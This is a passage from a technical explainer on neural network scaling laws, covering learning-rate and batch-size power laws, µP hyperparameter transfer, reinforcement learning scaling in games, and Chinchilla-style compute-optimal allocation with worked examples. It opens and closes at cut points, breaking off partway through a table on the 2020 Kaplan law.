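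Durand and Lesley calculated that the mismatch could explain the whole 8 per cent if a formula for the effect of speed and size on lift applied to their blades. Shaft angle was another possible cause, because in flight the propeller shaft tilted by up to 10 degrees from the direction of travel, while the model's shaft always pointed straight into the wind. The model airplane also lacked a tail, though they judged the tail too far from the propeller to matter. Their tests did not separate these causes. A few model tests that came too late to include in full suggested that the true disagreement was somewhat smaller.

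An engineer can deal with such a mismatch by measuring how the result changes with size and correcting for it, or by redesigning the small version to match the large one in the respects that matter. Deep learning researchers have tried both approaches with the learning rate.

### Fitting a formula to the best settings

The direct approach is to find the best learning rate at several small sizes, fit a curve through these values and extend it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this with about 3,700 language models, which took nearly a million GPU-hours to train. Their networks had between 60 million and one billion weights, not counting word vectors, and trained on 2 to 100 billion tokens. For each combination of model size N and training tokens D, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and noted which pair gave the lowest loss. On logarithmic scales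 the best values fell close to straight lines, which means that they followed power laws:

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

best batch size, in tokens = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

For 100 million weights and 10 billion tokens, the first formula gives a learning rate of 0.0042. With ten times as many of both, it gives 0.0016. The best rate falls with model size and rises with training length. One passage in the paper describes the best rate as rising with model size, but the fitted exponent is negative, which agrees with earlier work. The best batch size hardly depends on model size, and in the same example it rises from about 300,000 tokens to 1.1 million.

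To test the formula, Li and colleagues trained 120 models with one billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, a combination they had not used to fit it. The formula's settings gave a loss 0.09 per cent above the lowest of the 120, or about 0.002 on a loss of 2.3. Settings from older formulas gave losses between 0.4 and 1 per cent above the lowest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older formulas. Many developers lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of a run, whereas Li and colleagues lowered it to 0.00001 whatever the peak was. When they tried the usual schedule, the best peak rate was lower, so a formula fitted under that schedule will recommend rates that are too low for the schedule Li and colleagues used.

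The test also covers only a modest jump, to a model with at most about twice as many weights as those in the fit and five times as many tokens. The result is encouraging partly because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a somewhat wrong learning rate raises the loss only slightly. The same flatness protects a developer who extends the formula to hundreds of billions of weights from small errors in the learning rate, but at that scale the error may no longer be small.

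### Choosing the runs for the fit

Few groups can spend a million GPU-hours on two hyperparameters. Chen, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search*, adapted Bayesian optimisation to the problem. Instead of looking for the lowest loss, their search looks for the run that will teach it most about the power law, relative to the run's cost:

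1. Fit a surrogate to all the runs so far, with model size, number of tokens and learning rate as its inputs.
2. Draw many loss surfaces that are consistent with the surrogate. Find the best learning rate on each surface at several sizes. The spread of these values shows how uncertain the best rate is at each size.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the best rates, and calculate how uncertain its coefficients are.
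4. For each candidate run, estimate how much its result would reduce this uncertainty, and divide by a measure of its cost based on N × D.
5. Train the candidate with the highest value and start again. Stop when the line gives a precise enough learning rate at the target size.

Most of the runs that this method selected used less than 6 per cent as much compute as one run at the target size. Larger models can still be worth the extra compute, because they can make the prediction more precise. For example, an experimenter who can measure the best learning rate to within about 25 per cent at any size might want to predict it for 10 billion weights. A line through measurements at 10 million and 30 million weights leaves the prediction uncertain by a factor of 6.6. If the second measurement is at 300 million weights instead, the factor drops to 1.7. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that grid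 search did better when they spread the budget across sizes than when they concentrated it on small ones.

They repeated each test ten times and reported that the method reached an accurate law with less than a tenth of the compute that grid search and the other methods needed. The number of runs may not fall by as much, since the method tends to select runs that use little compute. One test used a statistical model of Li and colleagues' results, and another trained real networks of 9.4 million to 600 million weights.

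The method assumes a power law. If the curve of best rates bends beyond the largest run, the method will still fit a straight line, and its estimate of the uncertainty may be small because it is calculated on the same assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation would then be biased. Their stopping rule does not protect against this, so a check at an intermediate size is still worth running.

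### Rescaling the network so that the best value stays put

The alternative is to parametrize the network so that the best learning rate doesn't change as the network gets wider, which removes the need to predict it. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues developed this approach, called maximal update parametrization or µP, and applied it to large models in *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer*. It plays much the same role as similitude, because it keeps the size of certain quantities inside the network constant as width increases.

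The idea follows from a short calculation. Take one output of a layer with n inputs,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each input x is roughly of size 1. At the start of training, the weights are random and the terms partly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of n. To keep y at a constant size, the initial weights must shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

During training, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on the input. The changes therefore tend to line up with the inputs instead of cancelling, and one step changes the layer's output y by about η × n. If a network becomes 16 times as wide and η stays the same, each step changes y 16 times as much, and training may become unstable. Dividing η by 16 returns the change in y to its original size.

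The same reasoning, applied to each part of a transformer trained with Adam, gives these rules for a network of width n:

| Part of the network | Spread of the initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors at the input | Constant | Constant |
| Matrices inside the layers | Proportional to 1/√n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Matrix that produces the output | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |

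The word vectors keep the same learning rate because each token selects one vector, so a wider network adds no terms to any sum. µP also changes attention, which compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them in pairs and adding the products. Transformers normally divide the result by √d, which suits random lists, but training makes the lists correlated, so µP divides by d.

An experimenter can now tune a narrow network and copy the result to a wider one. If the best base learning rate at width 256 is 0.01, a network of width 4,096 uses 0.01 for its word vectors and 0.01/16 = 0.000625 for the matrices inside its layers. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a network of 40 million weights and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion. The larger network beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the final training.

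The derivation of µP describes what happens as width grows without limit while depth, batch size and the number of training steps stay fixed. In practice, developers usually make larger models deeper as well as wider and train them on more tokens. Li and colleagues, who propose a rival method, correctly note that µP and its extensions give no rule for adjusting the learning rate for more data or a different kind of text, and don't predict the batch size. By their formula, ten times the tokens roughly doubles the best learning rate for the same network.

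The two approaches are hard to compare directly because µP gives different parts of the network different learning rates, while the formula of Li and colleagues gives one rate for the whole network. If only the width n grows, the number of weights N rises roughly as n². Under the formula, the best rate then falls as n^(−1.43) with a fixed amount of data, and as n^(−0.81) if the tokens grow in proportion to the weights. The 1/n scaling of µP lies between the two.

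### A learning rate that hardly changes and a model size that goes backwards

Trends found in language models may not hold elsewhere. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, in which a program generates new levels. At each of seven compute budgets, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations, they tried seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four model sizes. They fitted power laws to the budgets up to 10¹⁶ and tested them at the highest budget.

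As in language models, the best batch size grew with compute. The best learning rate stayed almost constant, falling slightly in Starpilot and rising slightly in Craftax. When Zheng and colleagues included the runs at the highest budget in the fit, the best learning rate fell with compute in both games, with exponents of −0.023 and −0.082. They don't explain the reversal in Craftax, but the most likely reason is that the slope is close to zero and the best settings in each game are noisy, so a little more data can change the slope's sign.

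With these exponents, the best learning rate falls by 15 per cent in Starpilot and 43 per cent in Craftax when compute grows a thousandfold. Under Li and colleagues' formula for language models, it would fall by about 75 per cent if model size and tokens grew by the same factor. Applying that formula to these games would therefore give a learning rate that was much too low.

The formulas fitted to the games themselves worked well at ten times the compute. In Starpilot, the predicted settings scored 32.02, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in the grid. In Craftax, they scored 63.46, compared with 64.76 for the best. Uncertainty about the sign of an exponent did little harm because the predicted rates were still near the middle of a broad region of good settings.

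The best model size varied less regularly with compute in Craftax. Of two networks compared at equal compute, the larger one did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. A researcher who had only the first two budgets would have concluded that networks should be smaller when more compute is available.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the rules of the game cause this. On most levels, the player has to defeat eight enemies before the door to the next level opens. On the first level, the door is open from the start, but it is hard to reach. The agents first learned to fight. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ operations they learned to reach the door, which earned a higher reward, and stopped fighting on the way. Since they were replacing one skill with another, they didn't need a larger network to store both, and a smaller network did better because it got more practice for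 the same compute. The agents' records fit this account, since success at entering the second level rose as success in fights fell. However, no experiment changed the rule about the door to see whether the reversal disappeared.

A power law for the best model size, fitted to results between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, gave a prediction for 10¹⁸ operations that was within 3 per cent of the best size in Craftax but 31 per cent too high in Starpilot. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every game has a scaling law, because the result depends on how the game's rewards are arranged.

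### When the better design depends on compute

A change of scale can also alter which of two designs is better. Take two invented designs whose losses follow these curves, where C is the training compute and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute:

Design P: L = 1.9 + 40 × C^(−0.07)

Design Q: L = 1.9 + 64 × C^(−0.08)

| Training compute | Loss of P | Loss of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.10 | 4.22 |
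| 10²⁰ | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| 10²² | 3.05 | 3.01 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.74 | 2.67 |

Q starts behind because of its larger coefficient, but its steeper exponent makes its loss fall faster. The curves cross where 40 × C^(−0.07) = 64 × C^(−0.08). Rearranging gives C^(0.01) = 64/40, so

C = 1.6^(1/0.01) = 1.6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁰.

A team that compared the two at 10¹⁸ operations would find P ahead by 0.12, far more than seed noise. Running more seeds would only increase its confidence in the wrong choice for its large model. A second comparison at 10²⁰ operations would be more useful because it would show P's lead shrinking to 0.02. Muon's shrinking lead over AdamW is a similar reason for caution. Hugging Face's working rule, that a small run can rule out a harmful change, assumes that the ranking won't reverse in this way at larger scale.

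Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured two real curves with different exponents. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. Both kinds trained on the same web text, with learning rates tuned separately for each kind, and had between 1.6 million and about 29 million weights. The fitted curves were

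transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

These curves cross at (86.2/39.7)^(1/0.026), or about 9 × 10¹² operations. Below that point, the formulas predict that the LSTM does better. But the fit started at 10¹⁶ operations, about a thousand times higher, so it gives little reason to expect an LSTM to do better there.

Above the crossing, the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute that developers typically used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, and got a factor of 77. Someone who had tested the transformer only on very small networks would therefore have underrated it.

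An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small networks and found a combined factor below 10. Extending their scaling curves to 2023 compute budgets raised the factor to 3,360, which helped explain the gap. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain came from the move to transformers and from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data.

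The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because it extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² operations from curves for networks small enough to train on a few GPUs in a day. If the true gap between the exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the losses at 10¹⁶ held at their measured values, the total would be 485 or 35,860 respectively. The LSTM's exponent may also reflect incomplete tuning. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Their broader claim that the advantage grows with scale has better support, because the growth is visible within the range they measured.

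They also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, which they treat as practically equal, which would mean the improvements help by about the same factor at every scale. But a gap of 0.004 multiplies the modern design's advantage by about 1.8 between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations. That is small compared with the transformer's lead over the LSTM, but larger than most of the individual improvements that architecture ablations are used to detect.

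Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some designs do worse than current ones at small scale but would do better at large scale. Because developers screen ideas in small runs, they would reject such a design without testing it at large scale.

### From loss to task scores

All of these methods predict either a setting or a loss, but the people who pay for a large model usually care about what it can do, such as solve mathematics problems or write working programs. Forecasters therefore often convert the predicted loss into a predicted task score, using the relation between loss and score in small models.

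In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on this second step and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely.

One reason is that most tasks reward only a complete answer. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct tokens in a row, and the model gives each correct token the same probability p. The loss on these tokens is −ln p, and the chance of a correct answer is p²⁰:

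| Probability of each correct token | Loss on these tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 67% |

The loss improves steadily down the table, while the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Researchers call such a late rise emergence. A forecaster who has only the small models at the top of the table has almost no trend in the scores to fit. On some other tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. A curve fitted to small models can then point in the wrong direction.

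The overall loss can also obscure changes on the tokens that matter. If one token in a thousand determines whether answers are correct, cutting the loss on those tokens by 1.0 lowers the average by only 0.001, which would be indistinguishable from seed noise. Two models with the same loss can therefore have quite different scores.

Researchers who have successfully predicted task performance reply that forecasters should transform the score or choose a better measure. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that some studies find clear linear trends after a transformation. In the example with 20 tokens, the logarithm of the success rate is exactly −20 times the loss, so the steep curve becomes a straight line. However, a success rate near 1 per cent is hard to measure accurately enough. One solution is to record the probability that a model gives to a correct answer. This helped Magnusson and colleagues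 with programming but not with mathematics.

Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem with their games. The average score didn't predict larger runs well, because points don't rise smoothly with skill. They replaced it with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Every trained agent played the same 1,024 game levels, and the researchers counted how often each agent outscored each of the others. The resulting ratings rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In Starpilot, ten times the compute added 241 Elo points, which means the stronger agent would outscore the weaker one about 80 per cent of the time.

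They fitted the line to budgets up to 10¹⁷ operations and tested it on larger ones. At 10¹⁸, its errors corresponded to about 6 percentage points in the win rate. At 10¹⁹, it overestimated the ratings in both games by about 80 Elo points, or 11 percentage points in the win rate. These forecasts were far better than those from the average score, but an Elo rating only compares agents with one another, so a developer can't tell from it whether the next agent will be able to open the door to the third level.

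## Fitting a compute-optimal scaling law

A company about to train a large model usually knows its training compute, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. Since C ≈ 6ND, it can use this compute to train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on many. With 5.88 × 10²³ operations, for example, it could train 280 billion weights on 350 billion tokens, or 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss.

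The company can't find this split by a sweep at full size, because each run would use the whole budget. Researchers therefore train many smaller models, find the best split at each of several small budgets, and extrapolate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this at DeepMind with more than 400 transformers of 70 million to 16 billion weights. They used three procedures, and most later studies use a version of one of them.

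### A formula for the loss

One of the procedures starts from an explicit formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to finished runs. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "She was born in", and no model can predict with certainty which one the writer chose.

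A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the further loss from training on only D tokens, with a limited number of steps and one pass through the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues took this three-part form from a standard way of splitting up prediction error. Theory for very simple networks also suggests exponents of about 0.5, but their fit gave lower values, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

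No term in the formula contains both N and D, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers. Doubling the training tokens therefore lowers the predicted loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. This is an assumption that a different formula could drop.

### Deriving the best split

With C fixed, the model size determines the number of tokens: D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula gives

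L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where a slight increase in N changes the two by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Combining this with D = C/(6N) gives the best model size and number of tokens:

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(1−a),

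where

a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The allocation exponent, a, determines how the best model size grows with compute. If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and a hundred times the compute should go to a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as many tokens. If β is larger than α, extra tokens reduce their part of the loss quickly, so more of the additional compute should go into model size. The best number of tokens per weight is the same at every scale only if a is exactly 0.5, so a rule of thumb such as 20 tokens per weight depends on a being close to 0.5.

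### A worked allocation

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from losses that they recovered from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose that a company has 5.88 × 10²³ operations. It can calculate the best split as follows:

1. a = 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 0.5126.
2. G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) = 0.1196.
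3. C/6 = 9.8 × 10²², and raising this to the power 0.5126 gives 6.10 × 10¹¹.
4. N = 0.1196 × 6.10 × 10¹¹, or about 73 billion weights.
5. D = 9.8 × 10²² / (73.0 × 10⁹), or about 1.34 trillion tokens.

That is 18.4 tokens per weight. The predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0803 + 0.0764 = 1.9739, so at this scale less than a tenth of the loss comes from the limits on model size and data.

This is the compute budget of Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and by this formula its loss should be within 0.0001 of the minimum. Larger departures from the best size also raise the loss only slightly. With the same compute, a model half or twice the best size would have a loss about 0.005 higher than the minimum, and one a quarter or four times the best size would have a loss about 0.02 higher.

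A developer who slightly misjudges the best size therefore loses little. But the flat minimum is hard for researchers to locate, because seed noise may shift the losses by as much as 0.005. They need to train models well away from the best size, where the differences in loss are larger than the noise. The minimum is easier to locate at the smaller budgets used in the experiments, because the loss rises more steeply on both sides of it.

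### Lowest loss along training curves

For one of their procedures, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to over 10 billion weights, four times at each size. The longest run at each size used 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. In every run, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, reaching a tenth of its peak at the planned end.

Compute accumulates during a run, so a single run gives losses for many values of C. The researchers smoothed and interpolated the loss curves. At each of 1,500 values of C, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had seen by that point. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of these sizes and token counts, which gave an allocation exponent of 0.50.

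The procedure uses the loss recorded partway through a run to estimate the final loss of a shorter run that ends at that point. This estimate is generally too high, because the loss improves as the learning rate falls, and the rate is still high in the middle of a run. When Hoffmann and colleagues scheduled the learning rate to fall over a period more than 25 per cent longer than the run, the final loss was clearly worse. They attribute the error in a 2020 scaling law partly to this kind of mismatch. In their own data, all 1,500 of the lowest losses came from the last 15 per cent of a run, so the mismatch should be small.

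The 1,500 points contain far less information than 1,500 separate runs would. Neighbouring points often come from the same run, so one lucky seed can affect many of them.

### IsoFLOP curves and industrial experiments

An IsoFLOP curve plots loss against model size for a fixed amount of training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues measured nine of these curves, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion weights, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The learning rate reached its lowest value at the end of every run, and they used only the final losses.

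On a logarithmic scale of model size, each set of losses forms a valley. The researchers fitted a parabola to it,

L = p(log N)² + q log N + r,

whose lowest point is at log N = −q/(2p). They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the nine best sizes against the logarithms of the budgets. The slope gave an allocation exponent of 0.49. When they repeated the experiment with four budgets on other text, they got 0.50 for a collection of web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

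The formula from the worked example can supply an illustration. At 10²⁰ operations, it gives these losses for three model sizes:

| Model size | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.3 billion | 2.5668 |
| 1 billion | 16.7 billion | 2.5546 |
| 2 billion | 8.3 billion | 2.5878 |

The parabola through these points has its minimum at 852 million weights, while the exact answer is 853 million. If seed noise raised the loss of the smallest model by 0.005, the minimum would move to 896 million, an error of 5 per cent. Training more sizes averages out some of this noise.

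The parabola only approximates the loss curve. The size term raises the loss of models that are too small, the data term raises the loss of models that are too large, and the two terms rise at different rates unless α equals β. The curve is therefore slightly lopsided, and the parabola is accurate only near the minimum. The experimenter also has to choose model sizes on both sides of the minimum before knowing where it is. Both problems can bias the result.

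Industrial experimenters have used curves in this way for much longer. Box and Wilson, in *On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (1951, reprinted in 1992), developed response surface methods for the chemical industry, where an experimenter might look for the temperature and pressure that give the highest yield. NIST's training slides, *Optimization Designs*, explain that a sloping plane often approximates the surface well enough far from the best settings. The experimenter runs a few trials, estimates the slope and moves uphill. Close to the optimum the surface curves, so the experimenter fits a quadratic and moves to its peak.

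An IsoFLOP parabola is a response surface of this kind with one design variable, the logarithm of model size. The lecture notes *Response Surfaces* compare the quadratic step to Newton's method, which approximates a function by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's optimum. The experimenter has to run a trial to learn the function's value at any point, as a deep learning researcher has to train a model.

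In industry, results were often available within days, hours or even minutes, as Box recalled in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods*, so an experimenter could try the predicted optimum and run another round if it was wrong. But a developer uses the IsoFLOP minima to choose a model size for a much larger budget and probably trains only one model at that budget. The largest budget in the IsoFLOP experiments was about 190 times smaller than that of Gopher, the DeepMind model with which Hoffmann and colleagues compared their predictions. When the fit is extrapolated that far, an error of 0.02 in the allocation exponent changes the predicted model size by 11 per cent.

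In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box described a game in which one player chooses a strategy for exploring an unknown surface and a devil's advocate then chooses the surface. The devil's advocate picks a surface with large interactions if the player changes one factor at a time, and one with many bumps if the player always moves uphill. If the player runs IsoFLOP experiments, the devil's advocate might pick a surface where the best model size follows a straight line at small budgets and bends away from it at large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some bending in their training curves and warned that their power laws might overestimate the best size of very large models.

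Even so, the method became popular. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists users at Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. With nine budgets, the method requires 29 fitted numbers, three for each parabola and two for the final line, while the loss formula has only five constants. The method is attractive because each fit is easy and none requires a search through many combinations of constants.

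### Fitting the whole surface

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the loss formula directly to the final losses from both sets of runs. For each run, they took the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, r, and converted it to a penalty with the Huber loss:

penalty = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ × (|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

They set δ to 0.001, so the penalty grows quadratically for errors up to about 0.1 per cent and linearly beyond that. An error of 1 per cent counts 19 times as much as one of 0.1 per cent, compared with 100 times under squared errors. This reduces the influence of runs that went badly for some unrelated reason. With larger values of δ, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger, held-out runs poorly.

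The researchers used L-BFGS, an algorithm that starts from a guess and improves it step by step, to find the constants with the lowest total penalty. It can stop at constants that no small change improves, even if a distant set would fit much better. They therefore ran it from every combination of five starting values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B. They kept the best result from these 5 × 5 × 5 × 6 × 6 = 4,500 starting points.

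This approach assumes the formula holds across the whole range of model sizes and token counts, a stronger assumption than a parabola near each minimum. But it also predicts the loss for any N and D, including splits far from optimal.

The surface fit gave an allocation exponent of 0.46. For Gopher's budget, it put the best size at 40 billion parameters, while the training curves gave 67 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the bending and to the Huber loss giving little weight to small runs. Later work found a problem in the fitting procedure.

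### What readers need in order to check a fit

A fitted law depends on many decisions besides the choice of procedure. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li and colleagues tested how much these decisions matter by repeatedly fitting the formula under different conditions. They used the recovered Chinchilla data, results from another group's models, and results from their own transformers with 12 million to one billion weights.

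| Choice to report | Choice of Hoffmann and colleagues | What happened in the refits |
|---|---|---|
| How to count N | All weights, including word vectors | Leaving word vectors out changed the law substantially for one set of models, and more so at larger scales |
| Which runs to include | Final losses from over 400 models | Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per weight, or only those with at least 22, pulled the predicted optimum the same way |
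| Learning rate and its schedule | Fall to a tenth of the peak, matched to the run's length | Changing how they set the peak rate changed the law dramatically |
| Loss function for the fit | Huber loss on logarithms | Smaller changes, but still a wide range of recommendations |
| Starting points | 4,500 | Different sets of starting points sometimes gave very different laws |
| Held-out test | One large model, Chinchilla | None; comparison with published laws only |

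At large budgets, fits to models trained with at most 18 tokens per weight predicted an optimum below 18, and fits to models trained with at least 22 predicted one above 22. This is especially worrying because a researcher who tests only a narrow range around an expected answer may find that answer whether or not it is right. Li and colleagues recommend covering a wide range of tokens per weight at every budget.

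The starting points matter for a similar reason. When Li and colleagues fitted the recovered data starting from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, the algorithm hardly moved from them, although the full set of 4,500 starting points led to a better fit.

They also found that tuning the learning rate for each model made the fit less stable than using a fixed rate. They suggest that the best rate on the grid misses the true best rate by a different amount for each model, which adds noise. They recommend a fixed rate or one that follows a formula. But a fixed rate that suits large models better than small ones will distort the law in a consistent direction, even if the fit is stable.

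The rule C = 6ND gave almost the same laws as a detailed count of operations. Hoffmann and colleagues had also compared the two and found that they differed by at most 10 per cent for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion weights.

The refits show that the decisions matter, but not which ones are correct. Li and colleagues judged most of their laws by how closely these matched published ones, which is a weak standard when the published laws disagree. A better test is to predict the loss of a larger model before training it, or to train two models with the same large budget and see whether the recommended split gives the lower loss.

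Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher, which used about the same compute to train. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights and trained on over four times as many tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher, and predicted the text better on every part of the Pile.

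This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget, but it doesn't identify the best size, since a model with 40 billion weights might have done as well as Chinchilla. Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in other ways. It used AdamW instead of Adam, stored its weights more precisely during training, and had a slightly different data mix. In a smaller experiment, on a model with 680 million weights, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the optimizer and the extra precision together gave a clear improvement with the split unchanged.

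Many papers don't give readers enough information to check these things. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 reported a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, and 36 defined the variables. Analysis code was available for 19 papers. The survey's text gives this as 19 of 42, but its summary table gives 19 of 51, which matches the survey's other totals. Most papers that stated how many runs they used to fit a law had used fewer than 50, and only 13 papers had trained any model with more than two billion weights.

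The survey lists Hoffmann and colleagues as having left word vectors out of the parameter count N, although they state in their appendix that they included them. Including them makes little difference for large models, but word vectors can be a large share of a small model's weights.

### Training past the optimum

Many developers deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that about 20 tokens per weight is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also pays to run the model after training. Each token the model reads or writes takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls models inference-optimal when developers aim for the best performance within the limits on running them.

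The formula from the worked example shows what this costs in training. All four of these models have a predicted loss of 1.974:

| Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 billion | 0.77 trillion | 5 | 1.15 times the minimum |
| 73 billion | 1.34 trillion | 18 | the minimum |
| 36.5 billion | 3.38 trillion | 93 | 1.26 times the minimum |
| 18.3 billion | 24 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5 times the minimum |

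Training a model half the compute-optimal size to the same loss takes 26 per cent more compute, or 1.5 × 10²³ extra operations. The smaller model then uses 7.3 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations per token in use, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2.1 trillion tokens. Halving the model again requires a much larger increase in training compute, and a model with fewer than about 11 billion weights could never reach this loss, because its size term alone would be too large.

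If the company expects the model to process T tokens over its lifetime, it should minimise 6ND + 2NT instead of 6ND. The cheapest way to reach a given loss then satisfies

αA/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) × βB/D^β.

When T = 0, this reduces to the earlier condition. When T is larger, the size term should be larger too, so the best choice is a smaller model trained on more tokens. For a loss of 1.974, the model with 36.5 billion weights is the cheapest choice if T is about 8 trillion. The calculation assumes that an operation costs the same in training and in use, and that the company won't run out of new text.

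Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is an extreme case. It has 3 billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 tokens per weight. For the same training compute, the formula gives roughly 42 billion weights and 0.8 trillion tokens. That model would probably have a lower loss, but it would need 14 times as much compute to process each token and far more memory, so it would be useless on a small computer.

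The compute-optimal law predicts which model gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. SmolLM3's developers instead needed to know how good a model of a given size could become and how many tokens that would take. A fitted loss surface can help with this too, because it predicts the loss for any N and D, provided the fitted runs include models trained on very many tokens per weight. IsoFLOP parabolas are less useful here because the procedure keeps only the best size at each budget. According to Czech and colleagues, developers who deliberately train small and medium-sized models past the optimum mostly use surface fits or variations on them, but still often train their largest models close to the compute-optimal split.

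## Why the 2020 compute-optimal law was wrong

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues published a law that replaced the one in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models and little into more training tokens. Their power laws fitted the data well, but this advice was wrong, and other researchers did not work out why until 2024.

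### A law that favoured large models

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting word vectors. Most runs used the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, whatever the size of the model. In these runs, each batch held 524,288 tokens, and the learning rate warmed up for 3,000 steps, then followed a cosine curve down to zero at step 250,000, after about 131 billion tokens. For each amount of compute, the researchers looked for the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to these sizes and got an allocation exponent of 0.88.

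They knew that the fixed batch size distorted this result. Batches above a critical size waste compute, and the critical size grows as the loss falls. They therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with small batches:

adjusted compute = C / (1 + B/B_crit),

where B is the batch size they used and B_crit the critical one. By their fit, the critical batch is about 39,000 tokens at a loss of 6 and 1.07 million at a loss of 3. The adjustment therefore divides the compute by 14 in the first case and by only 1.5 in the second. It lowered the exponent to 0.73, the value they recommended.

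Suppose that a developer has trained a good model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens and now has a hundred times the compute. The exponents lead to very different plans:

| Allocation exponent | Model size grows by | Tokens grow by | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
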